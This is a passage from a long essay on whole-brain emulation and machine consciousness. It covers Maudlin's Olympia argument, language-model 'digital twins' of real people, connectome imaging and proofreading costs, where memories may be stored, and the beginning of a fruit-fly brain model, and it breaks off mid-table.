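In Chalmers's answer, what a machine computes depends partly on what it would have done in other circumstances. The American philosopher Tim Maudlin had argued in 1989 that this is a problem if experience depends on computation. Campero and colleagues summarise the problem by calling computation "counterfactually loaded unlike consciousness".

Suppose a machine has a minute of experience because it runs a certain program on a certain input. We record what its parts do during that minute and build a much simpler machine, which Maudlin calls Olympia, that goes through the recorded changes in order. Olympia can't respond to any other input, so it isn't running the program. We then attach copies of the original machine, ready to take over if anything departs from the record. The whole system would respond correctly to any input, so it does run the program.

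On the recorded input, however, the copies never move. If someone jams them, the system stops running the program, although every moving part moves exactly as before. Anyone who thinks the experience depends on the program must say that jamming the idle copies ends the experience. Maudlin found this unbelievable because he assumed that what a system experiences during some period depends only on its physical activity during that period.

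In 2022 the neuroscientists Albert Gidon, Jaan Aru and Matthew Larkum imagined a similar case with a living brain. A device records when every neuron fires while someone looks at a picture, then replays the recording by making each neuron fire at the recorded times. During the replay the neurons don't need one another's signals, so we can block the connections between them and the firing will stay the same. If the person still has the experience, the connections don't matter to it, and it is hard to see why the neurons should have to be in the same head. If the person doesn't, then blocking the connections removed an experience without changing when any neuron fired.

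In one of several functionalist replies, Eric Barnes argued in 1991 that we should look at what actually causes each step. In the original machine, each state produces the next, while Olympia's changes follow a prepared script. His argument also applies to the replay, where the device makes the neurons fire and they no longer affect one another. This explains why a recording might lack experience, but it is less clear that it helps with the jammed copies, because they weren't causing anything before someone jammed them.

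Colin Klein argued in 2008 that a system can run a program on some inputs without having the machinery for the rest. Computing would then depend on the dispositions of the active parts, and the idle copies wouldn't matter. Gary Bartlett has replied that this doesn't work, and that functionalists about experience face a dilemma. They run into Maudlin's problem if they require a system to be sensitive to other inputs, and risk attributing minds to rocks if they don't. *Counterfactuals cannot count* (Bishop, 2002) argues for the second half of this dilemma using a weaker version of Putnam's result. Over a limited time, every open physical system implements the trace of a program's run, so a rock would be conscious if a trace were enough for experience.

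A functionalist can also reject Maudlin's assumption and accept that idle parts matter. Whether a glass is fragile depends on what would happen if someone dropped it, even if nobody ever does. Pain, however, seems to be something that happens, not just a tendency like fragility. Integrated information theory also gives a role to idle parts, in the form of silent neurons. Chalmers says in a note that Maudlin's argument needs a full treatment of its own. He also says that a videotape of his life might go through the same sequence of states as he does without being a cognitive system. That seems right for thinking and understanding, which involve being able to respond differently to different things. For experience, Maudlin's argument remains a serious objection to functionalism.

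### Does computation need an interpreter?

Lerchner (2026), in *The Abstraction Fallacy*, revives Searle's conclusion with a new argument. Lerchner works at Google DeepMind, though PPC Land's *Google DeepMind researcher argues AI can never be conscious* (2026) reports that the paper doesn't represent his employer's views. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. Voltages and other large-scale physical quantities vary continuously.
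2. Computation requires a finite alphabet of symbols, such as 0 and 1.
3. A circuit can settle into stable voltages without help, but only a conscious "mapmaker" can make them symbols.
4. So computation presupposes consciousness and can't produce it.

He supports the third premise with the example of a device that steps through a fixed series of voltages. We can read the series as a melody, as the melody played backwards, or as a stream of share prices, and nothing in the voltages favours one reading over the others.

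This example has the same limitation as Putnam's clock, since it concerns a single run of a device that takes no input. A better example survives Chalmers's conditions. Suppose a circuit's output is high only when both its inputs are high. If high means 1, the circuit computes "and". If high means 0, the same circuit computes "or". Lerchner is right that labels depend on people. But the circuit responds to its inputs in the same way under both readings, and functionalists say that a mind depends on this pattern of responses, so their view doesn't require anyone to choose between "and" and "or".

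Lerchner argues that the grouping of voltages also comes from us. A rise from 2.0 to 2.1 volts is a real physical event, he says, but it disappears from the computation because whoever assigns the symbols gives both voltages the same one. Yet we can test whether the two voltages count as the same by raising the voltage and seeing whether the next component behaves differently. Ma and Kanai make the general point that, unlike a label, a claim about what will happen if someone changes one of a system's states can be wrong. Lerchner replies that calling something a "state" or a "readout" already involves labelling it. That is true of every scientific description, but the process described can occur without the label, as the pumping of blood by hearts did before anyone had a word for it.

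Lerchner also argues that a computer's symbols have no effects of their own, since a logic gate switches when a voltage crosses a threshold, not because anything hurts. But the same seems to be true of neurons, which also fire when their voltage crosses a threshold. Lerchner answers that experience in a living brain is made of the physical process itself. This may be true, but it is the view that the material matters, which the argument about mapmakers doesn't establish. *From Maps to Metabolism* (2026) defends much the same conclusion and explicitly states that consciousness depends on physical processes grounded in metabolism. Both papers allow that an artificial system could be conscious if it had the right physical make-up.

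### Inspecting a real machine

An inspector can turn these answers into tests. Computers are much easier to test than brains because an engineer can stop a computer, change a stored number and restart it.

Before the run begins, the inspector should ask whoever claims that the machine emulates a brain for a translation. It should specify which stored numbers represent which neurons and synapses, and how to find them if the computer moves them. If the claimant can supply the translation only afterwards, or if it grows with the length of the run, they may be fitting it to the machine's states, as Putnam did with the rock. The inspector should also measure how much computation the translation takes. Data that look like noise may be encrypted, so noise alone doesn't rule out an emulation.

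Next, the inspector should add a spike to one simulated neuron. The neurons it connects to should respond with the right strength and after the right delay, and the others shouldn't respond directly. If the machine is only playing a recording, the activity will continue unchanged. A table of ready-made answers might pass every test of its outputs, but it will have no separate part for each neuron that the inspector could alter.

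Nobody can test every state of such a machine, but the inspector can test a random sample. If 3,000 randomly chosen changes all have the predicted effects, the inspector can be about 95% confident that fewer than one in a thousand changes of that kind would not. Sampling could still miss a rare but important failure, so the inspector should also read the program and the circuit diagrams, which give reasons to expect the right behaviour in untested states.

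An inspector can also learn from changing things that shouldn't matter. A post in the magazine The New Atlantis points out that a tape can store symbols as magnetism or as coloured paint, and that every tape has both magnetic properties and a colour. Which of them matters depends on the scheme that connects the hardware to the instructions. The inspector can repaint the tape and see whether the machine does anything different, without asking the designer about the scheme.

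All these tests need a specification of what each part should do. CerebroSim, whose wiring is randomly generated, would presumably pass them as an implementation of its own program, but nobody has the specification needed to test it as an emulation of a particular person.

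## Inferring a mind from what a person says and does

The easiest way to specify someone's mind would be to work it out from their behaviour, because this requires no brain scan and many people already leave behind years of messages, diaries and recordings. The hope is that a large enough record would fit only the mind that produced it.

### Turing's wager

Turing doubted that anyone could work out even a small computer program from its behavior. He had set one up on the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, it replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from these replies to predict its answer to a number they hadn't tried.

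It would take far too long to try every number:

10¹⁶ numbers × 2 seconds = 2 × 10¹⁶ seconds ≈ 630 million years

Turing suggested a thousand years as a reasonable time for the job. In that time, the challenger could try about 16 billion numbers, or one in every 630,000, and would have to guess the rule from those.

The replies do contain enough information to find a good rule. Suppose each unit of storage held 40 bits, so the whole program was 40,000 bits long. The challenger could collect replies to 2.8 million random numbers in about two months. Any program of that length that matched all these replies would almost certainly give the right reply to at least 99% of the remaining numbers. But the number of possible programs has about 12,000 digits, so nobody could check them all. The difficulty is the computation needed to find the rule, and modern encryption relies on much the same difficulty.

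Turing was answering people who said that human beings can't be machines because no set of rules covers everything they do. For example, no rule of conduct tells a driver what to do when the red and green lights come on together. Turing agreed, but he distinguished such rules from laws of behaviour, like "if you pinch him he will squeak". His program followed a law that nobody could find from outside, so failing to find the laws of human behaviour wouldn't show that there are none. He wasn't trying to show that nobody could ever describe a mind. Thwaites, Soltan and colleagues (2017), in *The difficult legacy of Turing’s wager*, draw a stronger conclusion. They read Turing as arguing that a complete mathematical description of the mind would take well over a thousand years, and find this persuasive after almost seventy years of neuroscience.

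People are easier to predict than Turing's program in one important way. The program could give unrelated replies to neighbouring numbers, whereas someone who enjoyed one detective novel will probably enjoy another. The wager also lets the challenger see only the program's replies. An engineer who opened the Manchester machine could have copied the program without understanding it, so the argument is much weaker against someone who plans to copy a brain by looking inside it.

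### Why outside tests can't identify a machine

A challenger who found a rule that fitted every reply so far still couldn't be certain it was the right one. The American mathematician Edward Moore proved in 1956 that, for any finite set of experiments on a machine from the outside, some different machine would give the same results. For example, a second machine could copy the first but also count its inputs, and start to behave differently once the count passed the length of the longest experiment.

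A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a light with two buttons. An experimenter presses the buttons for an hour and finds that one turns the light on and the other turns it off. A machine with two states would explain this. So would a machine with more states that behaves differently only after four presses of the "on" button in a row, if the experimenter never tried that.

Moore's result has an exception. If the experimenter can restart the machine at will and knows it has at most five states, they need only try all 512 sequences of nine button presses, because any two machines of that size that ever behave differently will do so on at least one of these sequences.

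This exception doesn't help with people. The test sequences might need about twice as many steps as the brain has states, and a brain has far too many states even if each neuron is either on or off. Nobody can restart a person either, so answering a question about their first day at school may change how they answer the next one.

We get to know people by assuming that simple explanations are more likely and that other people are broadly like those we already know. These sensible assumptions let us predict our friends fairly well. But they fill the gaps in our knowledge with whatever is typical, which is a poor way to recover what is particular to one person.

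### Block's lookup machine

Suppose somebody overcame these problems and built a machine that could reply to anything as the person would. Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that such a machine might still not think at all.

Block considers every conversation that two people could type in an hour. The number is huge but finite. A team of programmers picks out all the conversations in which the second speaker's replies make sense, perhaps by deciding what Block's Aunt Bertha would say, and records them on tape. When a judge types a sentence, the machine finds the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random, and types its second sentence. When the judge replies, the machine does the same with the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on. The machine will converse sensibly for an hour whatever the judge says, but Block says it has "the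 intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers did all the thinking in advance.

He compares this with a man who plays chess against two grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. The man plays brilliantly, but his games are no evidence that he is good at chess.

The obvious objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of twenty words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them:

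(10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰ = 10¹⁵⁰⁰ conversations

This is far more than the number of particles in the universe. Block also describes a smaller version in which the programmers write only one reply to each thing the judge might say. The conversation then branches only at the judge's 50 sentences, but there are still 10⁷⁵⁰ conversations.

Block answers that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking the claim that intelligence simply is the capacity to reply sensibly. This is a fair answer to that claim, but size matters a great deal when judging whether a real machine thinks. A machine that fits in a building and can converse sensibly for an hour on any subject can't be looking up all its replies, so it must be working some of them out. Its conversation is therefore better evidence of thinking than Block's example might suggest.

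Convincing conversation isn't conclusive evidence of a mind, because people are easily fooled. Block describes a program of about 200 lines, written by the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum, that imitated a psychiatrist by looking for words like "father" and responding with stock questions about them. Weizenbaum's secretary asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. Block suggests that a smaller set of recorded conversations, combined with tricks like these, might do as well as most people would in a long and boring test.

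*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processes, shows that it lacks intelligence. This is hard to accept on the basis of the hour's conversation alone, since the programmers have made sure that every reply in it is sensible. The machine would fail a longer test, but Block observes that people have limits too, and that nobody could pass a test that lasted 500 years.

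Block is also suspicious of machines much closer to an emulation. He imagines a computer that stores a description of all of someone's neurons and calculates how they will change. He says it is arguably not intelligent either, though he admits his argument is incomplete. In a note about a similar machine, he says the problem is that the causal relations among its states don't mirror those among our mental states. An emulation could avoid this problem, because it is supposed to reproduce the causal relations among a brain's neurons, but a machine could match a person's replies without mirroring the relations among that person's mental states.

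### A lifetime of words

A language model, which learns from large amounts of text to predict what comes next, is a more practical way to imitate someone than Block's machine. Zanichelli and colleagues imagine training one on a person's diary, but it would probably invent any childhood memory the diary left out. They also expect it to do well on subjects like those in the diary and to fail in new situations, because it hasn't captured what caused the person to write what they did.

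A complete recording of someone's speech would be a much better source than a diary. Suppose a person says 16,000 words a day for 80 years, and each word carries about 10 bits of information, as much as a choice among 1,000 equally likely words:

16,000 words × 365 days × 80 years ≈ 4.7 × 10⁸ words
4.7 × 10⁸ words × 10 bits ≈ 4.7 × 10⁹ bits

This is about 600 megabytes. The earlier estimate was 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits for the strengths of a brain's synapses, at 4.7 bits each, which is 100,000 times as much.

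If that estimate is right, and synapses vary independently of one another, then no method could work out the synapses from the recording, because many different brains would have produced the same words. Turing noticed a similar limit on teaching by rewards and punishments alone. The amount of information the pupil receives can't exceed the number of rewards and punishments, so he thought a child would have to be punished many times to learn a poem this way.

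But this doesn't show that the person is lost. Some of the variation between synapses may be noise, and much of the rest may be common to all human brains, in which case we could learn it from other people. If someone's memories and character take up only a small part of the brain's 4.7 × 10¹⁴ bits, they might fit well within 600 megabytes.

A large enough file could still contain the wrong information. People repeat themselves and never mention many of their memories. If someone broke a vase as a child and never told anyone, the recording might contain many remarks about the weather and nothing about the vase. An interviewer could learn more by asking about childhood accidents, and video would help because faces and movements reveal things that people don't say. But neither would recover a memory that never affected anything the person said or did while being recorded.

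### Imitations of real people

In 2023 the philosophers Eric Schwitzgebel, David Schwitzgebel and Anna Strasser tested how well a limited record works. They trained GPT-3, an early language model from OpenAI, on the writings of the philosopher Daniel Dennett, then put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and got four answers to each from the model. Experts on Dennett's work picked out his answer from the five about half the time, compared with a fifth of the time for guessing. The model often fooled the experts, but the test used short answers on subjects Dennett had written about for decades, so the record of his views on them was unusually large.

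A more systematic test is to compare an imitation's answers with the person's. But people don't always give the same answer twice, so an imitation should only have to match a person's answers about as well as the person would if asked again. Turing discussed a similar case, the differential analyser, a calculating machine that worked with continuous quantities and gave slightly inexact answers. A digital computer couldn't predict exactly what the analyser would give for π, but it could pass for one by choosing at random between 3.12, 3.13, 3.14, 3.15 and 3.16, with suitable probabilities.

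Park and colleagues used this standard in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024). They interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each and used the interviews to create language-model agents that answered as those people. The participants filled in the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, and did so again two weeks later. The researchers divided the agents' accuracy by the participants' accuracy in repeating their own answers:

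normalised accuracy = agent's agreement with the person ÷ person's agreement with themselves

Later papers give the overall result as 85% or 86%. This figure is adjusted for how often people repeated their own answers, so the agents matched fewer answers than it suggests, though people often quote it as the share they got right. On government spending on health, for example, agents running on OpenAI's GPT-4o model matched 70% of the answers. People repeated their own answers only about 77% of the time, so the normalised accuracy was 91%. On the space programme, the agents matched 33% of the answers, the same as random guessing among three options, and the normalised accuracy was still 45%.

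The survey also asked where people had lived when they were 16. The agents gave the right region 67% of the time. Some of the errors came from the participants, whose own two answers agreed only about 79% of the time, and normalising for this raises the agents' score to 85%. Even so, the agents often had to guess a basic fact about someone's childhood.

*Identity from the Outside* (2026) reports that agents given only people's demographic details, such as age and sex, scored about 70%. The interviews therefore added about 15 percentage points, and most of the score came from knowing what sort of person was answering. The paper describes the interview-based agents as the strongest evidence so far that a machine can imitate a particular person, but only on questionnaires and similar tasks. Nobody had tested whether the agents could hold a conversation with people who knew the participants well,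 or keep resembling the participants for years.

Later researchers have collected more data about each person. Twin-2K-500, a dataset that Toubia and colleagues published in 2025, contains more than 500 answers from each participant. Language models that use such data to answer as a particular person are called digital twins. According to *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026), the basic twins built from this dataset were 71.7% accurate on average, or 87.7% as accurate as people repeating their own answers. They reproduced only about half of the behavioural effects that researchers checked.

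The results in *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) are much less encouraging. Twins with detailed information about a person scored 0.748, and twins with only demographic information scored 0.746, a difference that could easily be chance. Both did better than random guessing, which scored 0.629 because close answers got partial credit.

Personal information added 15 points in one project and nothing in another, probably mainly because the second project tested the twins on questions unlike those in their data. If someone has spent two hours talking about their life and opinions, a language model can often work out how they would answer a survey on the same subjects. When a new question is about something else, the model has much less relevant information and relies on what similar people tend to say. This is roughly what Zanichelli and colleagues predicted for the diary.

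*Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) shows how a twin can predict roughly the average for everyone and still look accurate. Suppose most people score between 2.5 and 3.5 on a personality trait that runs from 1 to 5. A program that predicts 3 for everyone will usually be within half a point, even though it uses no information about individuals. It will do badly only with unusual people, for whom a personal imitation matters most. The researchers therefore checked people with low and high scores separately. Twins built from people's own writing often stayed close to the population average or to the model's default prediction. GPT-4 was the clearest exception, but only for some traits.

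Better language models and longer records should improve these results. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* cites evidence that training a model on people's past actions can help it predict their later ones. A future twin might reproduce someone's opinions and habits well enough to satisfy most of their friends. Its guesses about their childhood could also become very good, but if they never mentioned a particular event, such as a vase being broken, the only record of it may be in their brain.

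## Reading a mind from preserved brain tissue

To look in someone's brain for a memory they never mentioned, such as one of a broken vase, scientists would need a connectome, a map of the brain's neurons and the synapses that connect them. Mapping synapses throughout a brain requires taking it apart, so scientists can do this only after the person has died.

### From a brain to a stack of images

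The first step is to preserve the brain. Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie (2025), in *What are memories made of?*, use the example of aldehyde-stabilised cryopreservation, in which technicians treat the brain with chemicals that hold its molecules in place, then cool it for storage. This preserves the connections between neurons, and researchers expect proteins, fats and genetic material to stay roughly where they were. But all electrical activity stops, and the differences in ion concentration that drive it disappear. According to *Structural brain preservation*, short-term memories probably depend on these temporary states and would be lost. Delays and mistakes can also irreversibly damage the tissue before the chemicals reach it.

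Next, researchers have to make very small structures visible. The thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's spikes, are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide, and the gap between two neurons at a synapse is 20 to 30 nanometres. To follow these fibres and recognise synapses, researchers need images with voxels (three-dimensional pixels) 10 to 20 nanometres across.

Nearly all existing maps come from electron microscopes. Researchers stain the tissue with heavy metals and either cut it into sections 30 to 100 nanometres thick or shave the surface away and photograph each new layer. The images show membranes clearly, so they reveal the shapes of cells and the positions of synapses. They show very little about which chemical a neuron releases, which receptors detect it, or which ion channels a cell has, all of which affect how the cell behaves. If a section tears or goes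 missing, every fibre that crossed it has a gap.

Expansion microscopy enlarges the tissue instead. Researchers embed it in a gel that swells in water until the tissue is perhaps 20 times as wide, so a light microscope can resolve the synapses. Fluorescent labels mark chosen proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues describe a 2025 method, LICONN, that traced neurons about as accurately as electron microscopy and also distinguished excitatory from inhibitory synapses. But researchers see only the molecules they label, about 20 proteins so far, and uneven swelling distorts the map. LICONN also took 6.5 hours to image a thousandth of a cubic millimetre. Schons calculates in *A Guide to Brain Emulation Models* that a whole human brain expanded to 24 times its width would fill 18 cubic metres and weigh about 19 tonnes.

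X-rays can pass through several millimetres of tissue, so X-ray imaging needs far fewer cuts and leaves the sample available for other methods. Its main drawback is that finer images require more radiation, which damages the tissue. It also usually requires a synchrotron, a large particle accelerator where imaging time is scarce. A group of synchrotron laboratories called SYNAPSE plans to image a whole human brain with voxels 300 nanometres across, small enough to show cells and long fibres but not individual synapses. X-rays have so far resolved synapses only in small samples.

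The fastest electron microscopes split their beam into 91 and can average about 200 million voxels a second. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that twenty of them could image a mouse brain in four years. For a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres, with voxels 10 nanometres across:

1.2 × 10²¹ voxels ÷ (2 × 10⁸ voxels per second) = 6 × 10¹² seconds ≈ 190,000 years

Ten thousand such microscopes would therefore need 19 years.

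### Tracing neurons and finding synapses

Software first aligns the images, and poor alignment causes many of the later errors. It then groups the voxels that belong to the same neuron. It can make a split error, which breaks one neuron into pieces, or a merge error, which joins two neurons. In a copy of a mind, a split error would cut off part of a neuron and all the synapses on that part, while a merge error would give a neuron connections it never had.

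Even very rare errors add up. If images are 20 nanometres apart, an axon one millimetre long runs through 50,000 of them. Suppose the software loses the axon in only 0.001% of images, which is Schons's example:

chance of tracing 1 mm without an error: 0.99999^50,000 ≈ 61%
chance of tracing 1 cm without an error: 0.99999^500,000 ≈ 0.7%

Some human axons run from the top of the brain to the lower spinal cord.

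Other software finds the synapses by their appearance and works out which two neurons each one joins. It can miss small synapses or mistake other structures for synapses. The images also give some information about a synapse's strength, since a 2021 experiment on mouse cortex found that larger synapses have stronger effects. Google's *A Browsable Petascale Reconstruction of the Human Cortex* (2021) describes a sample of human cortex in which "outlier" axons form unusually powerful connections with their targets. If rare connections like these matter a great deal to how a brain works, a map with nearly all of its synapses right could still leave out something important.

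### Correcting the errors

People called proofreaders check and correct the software's work. A fruit fly neuron takes them 20 to 30 minutes. In the human sample, experts spent more than 3.5 hours on each neuron, and the branching axon of one large neuron in mouse cortex can take 40 hours. At 3.5 hours each, the human brain's 86 billion neurons would take 300 billion hours, or a year of full-time work for about 150 million people.

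Better software should make proofreading much faster. In 2025 Google researchers described PATHFINDER, which generates many possible ways of joining the fragments and then identifies which results look like real neurons. They reported that it made proofreading 84 times faster, at about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. At that rate, proofreading a human brain would still take 18 billion hours. The test used high-quality images, so the gain may be smaller with poorer ones.

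Another approach is to give each neuron a barcode, a random combination of proteins that labels can reveal anywhere in the cell. If a fibre disappears at a torn section, researchers can then recognise it on the other side. With 25 proteins, each either present or absent, there are about 34 million barcodes, so more than 2,000 neurons in a human brain would share each one. But neurons with the same barcode are usually far apart, and Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that only about 10 million neurons would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to.

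Getting the barcodes into the brain is the larger problem. Viruses have to carry the genes for these proteins into living neurons, and one of the better viruses for injection into the blood reaches only 5% to 20% of brain cells. A person would also need the injection while still alive.

### How much of a brain anyone has mapped

By late 2025, the complete maps were all of very small animals.

| Animal | Mapped | Corrected by people |
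|---|---|---|
| Worm (*C. elegans*) | About 300 neurons, in about ten individuals | Whole nervous system |
| Fruit fly | About 140,000 neurons in a female's brain; a male's brain and nerve cord | Both maps |
| Mouse | 1 mm³ of visual cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses | About 1,700 neurons |
| Human | 1 mm³ of temporal cortex, with about 16,000 neurons and 150 million synapses | 104 neurons at first release |

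Researchers had also imaged whole brains of larval zebrafish and were still correcting the maps.

The human tissue came from an operation for epilepsy. It is less than a millionth of a brain, and proofreaders have continued to correct its digital reconstruction since the first release. The slab is only 170 micrometres thick, so many axons leave it before reaching their targets. Most neurons in the reconstruction would therefore be incomplete even if proofreaders corrected every error.

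### What a human map would cost

In 2025 dollars, the first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron. The fruit fly cost about $214 per neuron, and zebrafish larvae now cost about $100. At the zebrafish price:

86 billion neurons × $100 = $8.6 trillion

This estimate is probably too low for present methods, because mammalian neurons are larger and harder to trace. Schons puts the cost for rodents at about $1,000 per neuron. At that rate, a human brain would cost about $86 trillion.

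He expects the price to fall quickly. In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated that a mouse map would cost $200–300 million for imaging and $7–21 billion for proofreading. Schons now thinks one could be made for about $100 million in roughly five years, using expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER. Nobody has yet used any of these to map a whole mammalian brain, so his estimate depends on the methods working at a much larger scale. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) projects a price of about $1 per neuron by 2030, which would bring a human map down to $86 billion.

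Cheap proofreading wouldn't be enough to reach that figure. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume of a mouse brain, so imaging alone would cost $480–720 billion at the Wellcome Trust's prices.

### Two estimates of the data

In their report, Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that images of a human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes (a zettabyte is a billion terabytes). The website that Zanichelli and colleagues published with it gives 1 to 1.4. Both assume voxels 10 nanometres across:

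1,000–1,400 cm³ × 10¹⁸ voxels per cm³ = 1–1.4 × 10²¹ voxels

The report assumes two bytes per voxel, and the website's figure fits one byte. Their estimates for a mouse brain, one exabyte and half an exabyte, also differ by a factor of two. The website gives no reason for the change, so the one-byte explanation is an inference, but one byte can record 256 shades of grey, which may well be enough. The human sample produced 1.4 petabytes of data. Tom's Hardware's *Full scan of 1 cubic millimeter of brain tissue took 1.4 petabytes* scales this up to 1.6 zettabytes for a whole human brain, which is between the report's estimate and the website's.

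Compression can already make such images 128 times smaller without harming the tracing. That would reduce the total to between 8 and 22 exabytes, which a few large data centres could store. By the earlier estimate, storing the strengths of 10¹⁴ synapses would take only 59 terabytes. Researchers could in principle delete the images once software had extracted the wiring, but they would first have to know which details memories depend on, because any that the software had ignored would be lost.

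### Where long-term memories might be

To copy a memory, a scan has to capture whatever the brain uses to store it. Many neuroscientists think that long-term memories consist mainly of lasting changes in the pattern and strength of connections between neurons. If so, a detailed enough map of those connections (a connectome) would contain the memories.

There is good evidence that long-term memories don't need continuous brain activity. In some operations, surgeons cool patients and stop their circulation until the brain has no electrical activity, and the patients' long-term memories and personalities survive largely intact. Drugs that block protein production disrupt a memory if an animal receives them during or soon after training, but not six or more days later. Worms have also kept learned behaviour after researchers froze and revived them, although *Extending biostasis to pregnancy*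 notes that no independent group has repeated this result.

Other experiments connect memories to particular neurons and synapses. In 2012, researchers tagged some of the neurons in a mouse's hippocampus that were active during an experience, then made the mouse recall the experience by activating them with light. Later experiments erased memories and created false ones. However, activating a neuron may trigger a memory without showing where the brain stores its details.

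Many excitatory synapses sit on tiny bumps called dendritic spines. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues point out that in hippocampal neurons, these spines disappear in the cold and return in the same places when the tissue warms up. If memories survive such cooling in people, the spines can't be the only place they are stored. Something else must preserve enough information to rebuild the spines, and a map made while they were missing might leave that information out.

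Memories could also depend on chemical changes inside neurons, including changes to how their genes work, or on ion channels that make a neuron easier to excite. Other candidates are the fatty insulation around axons and the mesh of molecules outside cells. Electron microscopes can show the insulation but would miss most of the chemistry. If excitability stores part of a memory, two brains could have identical wiring and remember different things. But these mechanisms may all store the same information, in which case a scan would need to capture only one of them.

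### Recovering a sequence from the wiring

In 2009 the neuroscientist Sebastian Seung proposed that researchers might be able to read some memories from a connectome alone. Suppose a brain stores a tune as a chain of neurons, each of which excites the next. The map lists the neurons in no particular order, but it includes these connections:

C → A, A → E, E → B, B → D

The only order that follows the arrows is C, A, E, B, D. A computer could search for such an order among thousands of neurons and recover the sequence without recording them firing.

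If the software had split the axon between E and B, the reader would find two short chains and couldn't tell which came first. Real chains probably have many neurons at each step, so one error might do little harm. Working out the tune is harder, because the order of the neurons doesn't show which note each one produces. To learn that, the reader would have to trace the connections out to the muscles, or record from similar neurons in other animals.

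The proposal also depends on knowing what to look for. A tune is a sequence, so it makes sense to look for a chain, but nobody knows what pattern of synapses would represent a broken vase. Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues contrast memory with genetics, where biologists know that each group of three DNA letters specifies one building block of a protein. Neuroscientists have no such code for memory and don't agree on what its basic unit would be.

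### What neuroscientists think

Between August and October 2024, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues surveyed 312 neuroscientists. They found 33 of the respondents on a list of researchers who study the physical basis of memory, and 279 through the abstracts of COSYNE, a conference on computational and systems neuroscience. In their questions about preserved brains, they assumed perfect preservation.

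| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Do long-term memories consist mainly of changes in connections and their strengths, rather than molecular details? | 70.5% agreed |
| Could someone in principle read a specific memory from a static snapshot of a brain, including its molecules? | 45.6% agreed, 32.1% disagreed |
| Would a preserved brain keep enough information to decode at least some long-term memories? | Median probability 41% |
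| Could someone emulate an animal, memories included, from its preserved brain and recordings of other animals of its species? | Median probability 40% |
| Could they do so with recordings from the same animal? | Median probability 62% |

Far more survey respondents thought that memories are mainly in the connections between neurons than thought anyone could read a memory from a snapshot of the brain. These views are compatible, because reading a memory may require information that the snapshot doesn't contain. When asked what else might be necessary, 46.5% chose recordings of changing neural activity and 43% chose information about the animal's experiences and mental states.

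The median of 41% is also misleading, because the answers had two peaks, near 10% and 75%. Many respondents thought the chances were well below or well above even. For a human brain, the 40% estimate is more relevant than the 62%, because nobody has a realistic way to record all of a living person's neurons. How well researchers can instead predict activity from wiring is a separate problem.

Only 12.1% of the memory researchers and 7.3% of the conference group responded to the survey, and Kendziorra works for a foundation devoted to biostasis, the long-term preservation of people or their brains. The invitation didn't mention preserved brains, though, so it probably didn't attract people who were keen on them. The memory researchers gave a lower median than the others for decoding a preserved brain, 30% against 50%, but so few of them responded that this could be chance. The median respondent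 gave even odds that someone would emulate a human brain by about 2125.

### What it would take to decode a memory

Nobody has yet read a specific, non-trivial memory from a static map of a brain. Carboncopies, a group that promotes brain emulation research, describes a planned $100,000 prize for the first demonstration. The prize was still unclaimed in late 2025.

A simple test could use fruit flies. Researchers would train each of ten flies to avoid one of two smells, tossing a coin to choose which. A second team, which didn't know the results of the tosses, would map the brains and say which smell each fly had learned to avoid. The chance of getting all ten right by guessing is 1 in 1,024. Without the coin tosses, every fly from one batch might have been trained to avoid the same smell, and the team might recognise the batch instead of the memory. Ten complete maps would cost about $300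 million at $214 per neuron, or $1.4 million at $1 per neuron. Mapping only the parts of the brain involved in learning smells would cost less.

Identifying which of two smells an animal had learned would show that learning leaves a readable trace, but the survey's examples of a non-trivial memory were more demanding, such as a route through a maze or a password. The team would have to pick the right answer from many possibilities, using a rule they had worked out on other animals and fixed in advance. If they could adjust the rule afterwards, they could find almost any route in a map of that size.

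With a person, the test could be to read out a random password that they had memorised, written down and sealed in an envelope before they died. Nobody could check a claim about the broken vase this way, because no other record of it exists. The only reason to believe the claim would be that the same method had often been right about passwords.

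## Turning a wiring diagram into a working brain model

Researchers couldn't run even a complete and correct connectome of someone's brain, because it shows which neurons connect but contains little information about what each neuron does with its inputs.

The size of a synapse gives only a rough idea of how strongly a spike there affects the receiving neuron. The effect can be excitatory, making that neuron more likely to spike, or inhibitory, making it less likely, and wiring alone doesn't always show which. Some neurons in the retina release both an excitatory and an inhibitory chemical. A connectome also doesn't show how easily each neuron spikes, or which neurons affect each other through chemicals that drift through the tissue between them.

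The wiring diagram also lacks the rules by which synapses change with experience, and any record of what the neurons were doing when the brain stopped. The lost activity may matter least, since long-term memories seem to survive without it. The missing learning rules are a bigger problem, because a model with fixed synapses might hold a conversation for a minute but couldn't form lasting memories in the way people are thought to.

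### One equation and its missing numbers

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled a fruit fly's brain with leaky integrate-and-fire neurons, the type CerebroSim also used. Each neuron has a voltage, *v*, and receives a total push from other neurons, *g*:

T × dv/dt = (V_rest − v) + g
τ × dg/dt = −g

The top equation makes the voltage drift towards its resting value plus the push, and the bottom one makes the push fade. When another neuron spikes, *g* changes after a short delay by:

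s × n × W

Here *n* is the number of synapses between the two neurons, *W* is the effect of one synapse, and *s* is +1 if the sending neuron is excitatory and −1 if it is inhibitory. If *v* reaches a threshold, the neuron spikes and its voltage returns to rest.

| Term | Value in the fly model | Where it came from |
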